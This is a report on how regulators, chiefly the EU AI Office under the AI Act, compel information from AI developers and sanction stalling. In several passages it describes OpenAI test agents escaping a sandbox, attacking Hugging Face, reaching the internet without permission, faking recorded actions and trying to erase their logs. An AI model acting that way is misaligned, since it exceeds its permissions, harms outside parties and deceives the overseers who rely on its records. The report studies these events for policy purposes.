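# How regulators compel information from firms that refuse or stall, and how this applies to AI developers

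## Why regulators need information from firms, and how firms withhold it

An information demand is a legally binding order or request from a regulator to a firm to produce documents, data, answers or access. Examples include American subpoenas and civil investigative demands, and the European Union's requests for information. Competition authorities, tax offices and financial supervisors all depend on information demands because most of what they need to know about a firm is in the firm's own files. A regulator can buy a product and test it, but it needs the firm's emails and test reports to learn what the firm knew about the product, and when.

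Some firms refuse to give regulators information. Others stall by staying silent, delaying, answering only in part, raising unfounded objections or giving misleading answers. The regulator can then fine the firm, ask a court to hold it in contempt, decide the matter against it, restrain its assets or restrict its business. These powers developed in older fields of regulation and now matter for AI developers too. The European Commission gained powers of investigation under the EU's AI Act in August 2026, and by 1 September it had sent requests for information to more than thirty AI firms, as Boursorama (2026) reported.

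### What only the developer holds

Regulators of advanced AI depend on firms for information even more than most regulators do. Developers test their models before release to find out, for instance, whether they can break into computer systems, and often run these tests on versions that no outsider will ever use. Their incident logs record the steps a model took and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Their security records include the alerts that staff saw or missed. Unreleased models exist only on machines the developer controls. Regulators can't get the same information by testing the public product, because it may behave differently from the unreleased versions and have more safeguards.

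An outsider can have good evidence of an AI attack and still not know which model was behind it, as a break-in in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, rebuilt the timeline and went to the police, but wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an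 internal alert on 19 July led staff to the connection the next day, and that the company made it public on 21 July. The same account disclosed that in late May an OpenAI team had noticed agents posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

OpenAI then let METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's premises, about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR had no legal power to demand anything. OpenAI set the dates under study, could redact non-public information from the published text, and gave no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

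OpenAI cooperated voluntarily and did not stall, and METR praised its cooperation. Still, the terms affected what the investigators could find. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It handed over a much broader set only after METR pointed out the gaps, and the investigators then revised their report substantially. Until their third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plan, when it was an agent's name. METR also admitted that it needs good relations with developers, and that fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting. A regulator with a binding power to demand records would not depend on invitations, but it would still have to know which records to request.

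The outline of what a regulator should ask for is fairly clear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks should be investigated after incidents like the one involving Hugging Face: which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Establishing any of these requires the developer's records or staff.

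### How stalling looks from the regulator's side

Silence is the easiest form of withholding to recognise, because the deadline passes and the firm sends nothing. Even so, the regulator has to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a demand that went to a subsidiary without the documents.

Serial extensions are harder to object to because each request may be reasonable on its own. A firm might say that its logs are enormous, its engineers are busy, or it has just changed lawyers. But five three-week extensions add up to fifteen weeks, and the OpenAI agents needed only nine to get from their first message on 12 May to the end of the attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The regulator also cannot easily tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the time of each agent action within the time and computing power available. Nobody has suggested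 that this was untrue, but the investigators then built a workable approximation themselves, and OpenAI supplied twenty exact times to check it against. A regulator without technical staff would probably have had to accept OpenAI's first answer.

In partial production, a firm withholds some records but hands over so much material that the delivery looks like compliance. The regulator can't tell what is missing unless another record points to it. The METR investigators had such a record in the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because most of the transcripts lacked small parts, they estimated that they held a little over 90% of that activity. An investigator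 can run this check only with two sets of records that should agree, which is a good reason to demand more than one set.

Confidentiality claims are hard to deal with because they are often partly valid. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts of model reasoning, citing intellectual property, and competitors might well have learned something from more. But a good reason to withhold a document from the public does not always justify withholding it from a regulator. A firm is stalling when it claims confidentiality for everything and will not say which passages are secret or why, so that the regulator has to dispute each page.

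A misleading answer can do more damage than silence, because it may lead the regulator to close the file. The answer doesn't have to be false. Asked about security incidents, a firm could accurately reply that its products have had none, while leaving out an incident in an internal test. An honest firm can also be wrong. If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a sincere "no" would have been false. The regulator therefore has to find out what the firm knew when it answered, which requires more of the firm's records.

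Destroying a record leaves a visible gap, unless the firm deleted it on a routine schedule. At an AI developer, the system under investigation may also have tampered with the evidence. METR found that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and that many had tried to alter or erase their logs. It found no case where an agent had succeeded in rewriting past logs, but it could not rule one out. So a missing log at an AI developer does not by itself prove that a person deleted it.

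### Coercive and punitive sanctions

Whether the firm can still comply affects both what a sanction can achieve and what procedure the law requires. A coercive sanction ends when the firm complies. The standard example is a daily fine that runs until the firm hands over the documents. A punitive sanction punishes a past failure to comply, so it still applies if the firm complies afterward.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained why this matters in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a case about a coal strike. A Virginia judge had ordered a union to stop blocking mine entrances and threatening workers, among other things. After finding 72 breaches, he said he would fine the union $100,000 for each future violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. Over the following months he found more than 400 further breaches, and the fines passed $64 million. He called the fines civil and coercive,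 so he held no jury trial.

The Supreme Court disagreed. A fine for contempt of court is civil if it pushes the offender into obeying or compensates the other side for its losses. A daily fine for failing to do what a court ordered is civil because it stops when the person obeys. The union's fines failed this test because the union owed a fixed sum for each breach and could do nothing afterwards to reduce it. The judge had announced the fines in advance, but that didn't make them civil, since criminal law also announces its penalties in advance. Fines this serious, for months of breaches of a complicated order, were criminal and required a jury.

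Courts may impose a sanction with fewer formalities if the party can end it by obeying, because that party has less need of protection. Obeying does not end a fixed penalty, and in the Virginia case the same judge had written the rules, found the breaches and set the fines. The Court called the distinction between the two kinds of sanction "somewhat elusive" and cited several scholars who think it unworkable. The ruling concerns the contempt power of American judges, and it does not settle what a regulator must do before it fines a firm on its own authority, or what European law requires.

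The distinction between coercion and punishment separates the forms of stalling fairly well. A firm can still correct silence, delay or partial production, so a coercive sanction fits. An order to deliver the logs of one named test by Friday requires a single identifiable act, and it is easy to check whether the firm has complied. An order to cooperate fully and never mislead the regulator for the next two years looks more like the code of conduct in the mining case, and an American court might well treat fixed fines under it as criminal. Coercion cannot recover destroyed records, so the remaining options are punishment, compensation, or a default finding, which decides a disputed point against the firm because it withheld the evidence on that point. A misleading answer can warrant both a daily fine until the firm corrects it and a fixed penalty for having given it.

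### Starting gently, with something severe in reserve

A regulator with several sanctions has to decide where to begin. The best-known answer, from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), is to start with mild measures and move to harsher ones only while the firm fails to comply. This report calls this graduated enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite drew it as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, where most enforcement happens. Above it come a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. They offered these levels as an example and expected each field to have its own.

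Their argument for beginning softly rests partly on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. A strategy called tit-for-tat often does best in such games, with the regulator cooperating at first, retaliating as soon as the firm cheats, and forgiving it once it cooperates again. Braithwaite's interviews and observations in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes led to the same advice. He found that managers care about profit but also about obeying the law and doing their job decently. When firms are motivated by money, they take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that mostly punishes insults the people who meant to comply, and they start to resist.

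Inspectors also learn more when they try friendly persuasion than when they act like police. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety directors who took the inspector aside, said that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and pointed to the files that proved it. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a safety researcher whose warnings were not acted on. Such people have little reason to speak to an agency that never punishes anyone, so an agency with friendly inspectors must still be prepared to punish firms.

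This is why there is a severe sanction at the top, but a severe sanction on its own is a poor threat. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would not stand for it, and the station knows this. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator threats it can believably carry out. They also discourage delay. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a rational firm may hold out even when the benefits of complying exceed the cost, because holding out postpones the cost and may win concessions. Holding out stops being rational when resistance makes the penalty grow.

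The theory fits information demands, but tit-for-tat requires the regulator to notice when a firm has stopped cooperating, and several forms of stalling are designed to look like cooperation. If the regulator acts only on an obvious refusal, the firm may be able to stall for a long time.

It is also hard to learn much from a severe power going unused. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil production, and hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that the threat kept firms cooperative, but concede that the data could not measure the agencies' effectiveness. An agency too timid to act would have left the same record. Later evidence is disputed. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation*, which has the same title as the book, lists studies that support the theory,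 while other scholars stress how hard gradual escalation has been to carry out.

### The steps available

The steps for enforcing an information demand are roughly as follows, from mild to severe. A regulator may skip a step or lack the power to take it.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Demand | The regulator orders the firm to produce specified information by a set date. |
| Fine | The regulator charges the firm a fixed sum, or a sum for each day without an answer. |
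| Court order and contempt | A judge orders the firm to answer and penalises it if it disobeys. |
| Default finding | The decision-maker settles a disputed point against the firm that withheld the evidence on it. |
| Asset restraint | An order freezes or seizes the firm's property to secure compliance or payment. |
| Market restriction | The regulator limits or stops the sale of the firm's product. |

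How much a penalty affects a firm depends on the firm's size. The example developer used here is an invented AI company with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion a year, or about 55 million a day, in euros or dollars depending on the rule. The fines in the Virginia coal case would total a little over one day of its turnover.

Suppose this developer is stalling over safety records for a product that brings in 5% of its turnover, or about 2.7 million a day, and that it expects to lose the product if the regulator sees them. A flat fine of 100,000 a day would total 7 million over ten weeks, less than 4% of the product's revenue in that time. If the fine instead doubled every week, it would exceed the product's daily revenue in the sixth week, at 3.2 million a day. After ten weeks it would total about 716 million, or 3.6% of the developer's annual turnover. These figures are invented, and the law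 determines whether a given regulator may set a fine this way. But they show how a firm can lose less money by paying a large fine than by handing over the records, and why a fine's growth rate may matter more than its starting level.

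## What regulators can demand from AI developers today

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators unusually detailed powers to demand information from AI developers. These powers depend on whether the regulator is asking about a model or a product built on one. The Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot, and "provider" for the firm that places the model on the market. An "AI system" is a working product, such as the chatbot itself.

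The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. In July 2026, an amendment (Regulation 2026/1744) also put it in charge of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company that trains its own models and sells a chatbot therefore answers to the same office under two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the chatbot. The chatbot rules are stronger in several respects, although the most important safety records often concern the model.

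### Demands about a model

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that the Act already requires a provider to draw up, plus any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, what it wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must answer. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible if their answer is wrong.

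The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act, can ask the Commission to send one if the panel needs the information for its work.

It is uncertain how far the Commission can use Article 91 to get information about a developer's private testing. The Act has exemptions for research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these might cover the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.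 If so, the Commission could request the logs of an internal test from a developer that also sells an advanced model in the EU, because the logs are evidence of how it handles risk. A developer with nothing on the EU market would not be a provider, so Article 91 would not apply to it, though no court has ruled on either point.

If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also start an evaluation after the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Article 93 then allows it to require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three articles as a sequence designed to escalate, much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The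 provider can end the escalation by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

The fines are in *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did at least one of these things:

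- broke the relevant rules of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission required under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

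Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four failures. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring an information request or refusing access. He may have taken these figures from Article 99(5), which sets that cap for misleading answers about AI systems. A law firm's guide on Mondaq distinguishes the two caps. For the example developer, Christoph's figure would put the maximum fine at €200 million instead of €600 million.

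### How much access an evaluator gets

A right to evaluate a model is of little use if the developer decides what the evaluators see. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had no access to the main model involved. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled what the Commission may require. To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also specify how fast the connection must be, so that a provider can't comply by giving access that is too slow for testing.

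The access may include:

- an application programming interface (API), a connection through which the evaluators' software sends the model inputs and receives its outputs
- the source code
- the model weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using it

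The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. If evaluators could test only the public version, a refusal to help with a cyberattack might come from a filter around the model, and they would learn little about what the model could do without the filter.

Providers must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may require them to turn off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, because a provider could use the logs to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them. Providers have a legitimate worry about this, since they would lose their own record of what outsiders did with a very valuable asset.

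Access must suit the evaluation's aims, so a provider could argue that a demand for weights is excessive when API access would be enough. The regulation mentions access to weights but does not expressly allow the Commission to take a copy. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and follow security protocols.

The Commission may have trouble finding independent experts. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a provider over at least the previous twelve months. People who can evaluate the most advanced models often learned how by working with the companies that make them, and Christoph says there are very few qualified independent evaluators. A provider may raise concerns about an expert's independence, but the regulation gives it no veto.

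Some of the procedural rules deal with familiar ways of stalling, though none of them stops a firm from deleting its logs. A provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission has to consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. A file that doesn't open, or that contains a virus, counts as not received. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a firm justify its confidentiality claims document by document. If the firm doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

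An evaluation can show whether a model can break into a company's network, but not who at the developer saw a warning or why nobody acted on it. The Commission has to use Article 91 to get that information.

### Demands about a product built on the model

For AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can seek information by simple request or by decision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. A firm has no duty to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. It must obey a decision unless the Court of Justice overturns it. A simple request works well with a cooperative firm, but a firm that wants to stall can ignore it without penalty until the Office adopts a decision.

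The AI Office can also inspect the firm, remotely or on site. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, and seal rooms and files. They may ask staff to explain what they find, and record the answers. If the firm obstructs them, the national authority must help, calling in the police where appropriate. Some countries require a judge to authorise a search. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file.

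Inspectors can enter premises only within the EU, and the largest American developers keep most of their staff and servers elsewhere. Inspectors could question employees at a European office and look at what is on their computers. It is less clear whether they could insist on seeing records stored in the United States that those employees can open from their desks. The article covers records stored on any medium, but contains nothing about where the medium is.

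The AI Office may also order a firm to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. Many companies delete logs on a fixed schedule, so the logs a regulator needs may be gone by the time its request is ready. A retention order lets the regulator stop the deletion before it works out the details of its request.

Article 75c adds the sanctions. A firm that disobeys a decision faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under Article 99(4) of the Act. A firm that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to 1% or €7.5 million under Article 99(5). For a large company, the maximum fine for misleading the AI Office about a chatbot is a third of the maximum for refusing to answer a decision. For models, Article 101 sets the same maximum for both.

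The AI Office can also compel these firms to comply by imposing periodic penalty payments, which a firm owes for each day it fails to comply. The ceiling is 5% of average daily income or turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the example developer. The drafting is clumsy, and someone could read it as 5% of a whole year's turnover for each day, or €1 billion a day, but the legislators can hardly have meant that.

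The AI Office can use these payments to make a firm answer a request made by decision, submit to an inspection, answer fully during one, or correct a breach. The list leaves out orders to retain data or to give access to an AI system. The AI Office could argue that both fall under another item, the duty to "submit to an investigation". If that argument failed, the Office could still impose a fixed fine for disobeying either order, but the fine would not grow by the day.

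### The missing daily penalty for models

It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose daily payments on the provider of a model. Article 101 refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set amounts, but the sentence that grants the power to penalise mentions only fines.

Article 101 can arguably be read as allowing a daily penalty. Its drafters seem to have assumed that the power existed, and the extra words would otherwise have no effect. The Commission's implementing regulation also mentions periodic penalty payments several times in its rules on time limits. But that regulation sets procedures for decisions under Article 101 and cannot create a sanction that the Act doesn't contain. Its introduction also describes Article 101 simply as a power to fine.

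The case against is stronger. Article 75c lists what the daily payments are for, caps them, and sets the date they run from. Article 101 does none of this for daily payments, so a provider reading it could not tell whether it risked 5% or 50% of its daily turnover. EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and a passing mention is a weak one. When legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they also wrote an express power for AI systems and left Article 101 without one, though this may have been an oversight.

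Official and expert commentary does little to explain the stray words in Article 101. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission lists its powers over the most advanced models. The list includes requests for information, access for evaluations, risk mitigation, fines of up to 3% of turnover, and restrictions on the model's sale, but not daily payments. Christoph and the Mondaq guide also describe only fines, and neither discusses the wording of Article 101. The safer conclusion is that the Commission cannot impose daily payments on model providers.

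Without daily payments, the Commission has less leverage while a provider is stalling. A fine under Article 101 is punitive, but it still gives the provider some reason to answer early, because the Commission must consider how long the failure lasted when it sets the amount. However, the provider will learn that amount only at the end of the proceedings, and may reasonably hope to negotiate in the meantime.

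The rules on models also don't provide for inspections or retention orders. The AI Office can sometimes get around this when the same company makes both the model and a chatbot. If it has a question about the chatbot's safety, it can demand the relevant records by decision and enforce the demand with daily penalty payments. Some of those records will also contain a lot of information about the model. This probably won't work for a model that the developer has only tested internally, because there is no product to ask about. A provider that refused to hand over the records of an incident like the Hugging Face attack might therefore face only a fixed fine some years later.

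### The first requests, from August 2026

The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool, and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. They had mixed results while no sanctions backed them. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information. The missing information included a summary of training data that the Act already required.

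The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he has likely seen the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, also puts the requests in that week. The Mondaq guide dates them to 29 August, which can't be right for the first requests because Euractiv had already reported them.

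Accounts also differ on what the figure of more than 30 firms covers. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission's statement of 1 September gave the figure for all its requests and named no firm. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Euractiv and the Mondaq guide reported that more than 30 companies had received the copyright questions, and that some developers of the most advanced models had received a separate set on safety. In Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, the Commission's spokesman describes a single group of more than 30 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. It seems best to follow the Commission and treat the figure as the total. Both versions could be true if most of the firms that got safety questions also got copyright questions.

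The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by AI, and how they monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some providers received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission escalated to formal copyright questions for companies that had not published the training data summary or had not answered informal questions.

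According to Mätzler, the letters were headed "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a firm may ignore a simple request, but Article 91 has no such category, and a provider can be fined for ignoring any request under it. Euractiv nevertheless reported that a firm risks a fine for silence only after the Commission has sent a second request. The Commission may have decided to give providers a second chance, or it may have borrowed the label from other fields of EU law. Either way, the heading was risky, because a provider that ignored the first letter could argue that the Commission had led it to think answering was voluntary.

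The Commission has not yet had to face that argument. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. On 9 November she told journalists that the companies had answered the initial request and that the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg dates these questions to October, but Virkkunen's account is first-hand.

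In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Virkkunen explained the follow-up by saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, as happened at OpenAI for several days in July. A fine can't make a company hand over information it doesn't have, but a regulator could require the company to look for it.

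Checking the answers takes skilled staff, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups later wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

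OpenAI and Anthropic answered the follow-up questions too. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates their replies to 24 November. KultureGeek is a minor technology site and the date is hard to corroborate, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg in December that both companies had replied. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against the companies that month or in January, but the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone, so nobody yet knows how its powers would work against a provider that refused to answer.

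### The United States and the United Kingdom

American and British regulators mostly depend on general powers that predate advanced AI. Some American states have added duties to report.

| Law or body | Who may demand what | If the firm refuses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC special orders | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order written reports and answers. | The firm owes a small daily charge, and a court can order it to comply. | A daily charge large enough to matter to a big developer |
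| US: FTC civil investigative demands | The FTC can demand documents, answers and testimony in an investigation. | The FTC asks a federal court to order compliance. Disobeying the court is contempt. | Any penalty before a court has ruled |
| California: SB 53 | Large developers must report serious safety incidents and send risk summaries to the state. | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. | A new power to demand the records behind a report |
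| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers must report safety incidents to the state. | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. | Any effect before 1 January 2027 |
| UK: existing regulators | Data protection, competition and online safety regulators can demand information in their own fields. | The regulator can fine the firm. | A law aimed at developers of advanced AI |

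The FTC enforces American consumer protection and competition law. It can issue special orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent them to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to study chatbots that act as companions. It uses civil investigative demands when it investigates possible violations. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

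Neither instrument by itself puts much pressure on a large developer. A company that ignores a special order starts to owe the daily charge 30 days after the FTC notifies it of the default. Congress set the charge at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars, roughly the example developer's revenue per second. A company that receives a civil investigative demand can wait for the FTC to go to court and lose only its legal fees. Unlike the Commission under Article 92, the FTC also has no express right to test a model.

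California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developers write these summaries themselves and may leave out details that an investigator would want. A state attorney general who wanted the underlying records would have to use general subpoena powers. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several states were already investigating.

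In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. It has considerable technical expertise but no statutory power to compel access. The regulators that do have such powers have other responsibilities. For example, the data protection regulator could demand records of how a developer used personal data in training, but it would struggle to justify demanding the results of a hacking test unless personal data was at risk.

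## Writing a demand that will hold up against objections

A regulator with ample powers can still lose in court if it writes its demand badly. When it tries to penalise a firm for ignoring the demand, the firm will argue that the demand was unlawful or that its scope was unclear. If the court agrees, the regulator has to issue a new demand with a new deadline, and the firm has gained the time in between.

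Suppose a regulator asks the example developer for "all safety information" about its models. Almost every engineer at an AI company produces something that fits this description. The developer could send only the safety reports it has already published, and the regulator would struggle to prove that the developer had disobeyed. Even a developer that wanted to help would have to guess which information the regulator wanted.

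A demand that can support a sanction later should contain:

- the legal basis, so that a court can check that the regulator has the power it claims
- the purpose, meaning the suspected breach or the duty the regulator is checking, because courts judge relevance against it
- the exact items, described so that two people searching separately would find roughly the same documents
- the period the items cover
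- the deadline, from which any daily penalty will run
- the format, so that the firm can't deliver searchable logs as pictures of pages
- a named person who answers for the completeness of the reply
- an instruction to preserve the records
- a warning of the sanctions for silence and for wrong answers

Statutes prescribe part of this list. Article 91 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires a letter to mention the fines for wrong answers but not the fine for failing to reply. A careful regulator would mention both, particularly after the confusion over the heading "Simple request for information". In the United States, the FTC's civil investigative demands must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken, and describe each class of documents precisely enough for the firm to identify it. Someone at the firm who knows the facts must then swear that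 the firm has produced everything demanded.

A preservation instruction is useful even when the regulator has no power to order preservation. American law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, but prosecutors have to prove intent. A firm that received the instruction in writing will find it harder to blame routine deletion for the loss.

### The tests in American courts

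Three Supreme Court cases set the main tests for American agencies. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the official who enforced the federal wage law subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records. The publishers argued that he first had to show that the law applied to them. The Court disagreed, because finding that out was one purpose of the investigation. It required only that Congress had authorised the investigation, that the documents were relevant to it, and that the subpoena described them adequately without asking for too much. The official didn't need probable cause, the level of suspicion that police need for a search warrant. An AI developer that claims to fall below a law's size threshold could expect a similar answer if the agency has authority to investigate who is covered.

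*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) concerned reports that the FTC had ordered from salt producers under the same section of its statute that it uses for special orders today. The Supreme Court compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand for "all safety information" would probably be too indefinite, even if the agency had the authority to investigate.

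The third case, *United States v. Powell* (1964), was about a tax summons, though courts have since used its test for other agencies. The tax authority had to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that the material might be relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have the information, and that it had followed its own procedures. Judges will also refuse to enforce a summons meant to harass someone or pressure them in another dispute, but the person objecting has to prove the bad motive.

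Agencies usually pass these tests. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that criticizes broad agency demands, says courts rarely refuse to enforce a demand in the ordinary course.

### The tests in European courts

EU courts ask whether the Commission gave adequate reasons for its request, whether the information is necessary for the stated purpose, and whether the burden is proportionate. The leading cases come from competition law. No court has yet applied them to the AI Act, but Article 91 also limits additional requests to "necessary" information, so judges will probably start from the same cases.

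The Commission failed the first of these tests in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), where the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire to a cement maker because the reasons given for it were too brief, vague and generic. A regulator can be less specific early in an investigation, but the Commission had been investigating for more than two years by then, so the Court expected it to say more precisely what it suspected.

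The Commission has much more freedom to decide what information is necessary. The chipmaker Qualcomm fought a request for information up to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021) that the Commission decides whether it needs a piece of information. Judges ask only whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it establish whether the firm had broken the law. Unlike the American tax authority in *Powell*, the Commission may ask for more information even if it already has proof of a breach, for example to find out how long the breach lasted.

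Qualcomm also argued that the burden was disproportionate. Legal Era's *Qualcomm loses suit against EU Antitrust Regulator's Data demand* gives the company's estimate as at least €3 million and thousands of hours of work by fifty employees and sixteen outside consultants. Qualcomm lost in both courts. The example developer takes in €3 million in about eighty minutes, so it would need a stronger objection than the cost of complying.

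### Irrelevance and burden

The fullest test of these objections is a dispute between the Commission and Meta, then called Facebook, over how the company used data. In March 2019 the Commission asked for internal documents by category. The company chose its own search terms, and its outside lawyers decided which results were relevant. According to Alessi (2026), in *T-451/20*, the company submitted only a handful of documents, far fewer than the Commission had expected.

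The Commission itself then specified the custodians (the people whose files the company had to search), the period and many of the search terms. The company objected, and the two sides negotiated for months. In a new decision in May 2020, the Commission reduced the number of custodians from 58 to three, according to Alessi, and threatened a penalty of €8 million a day.

Meta still sued, complaining that terms such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down" were everyday English and would bring in many irrelevant documents. But the Commission had taken these phrases from the company's own emails, some of which a committee of the British Parliament had published. In one email, the writer gave instructions to deny certain companies access to Facebook's programming interfaces and called the strategic decision the "big question". In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General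 Court of the European Union found that the Commission could reasonably expect the phrase to appear in other messages about shutting out competitors. Any search will catch some irrelevant documents, and that alone did not make the terms unlawful.

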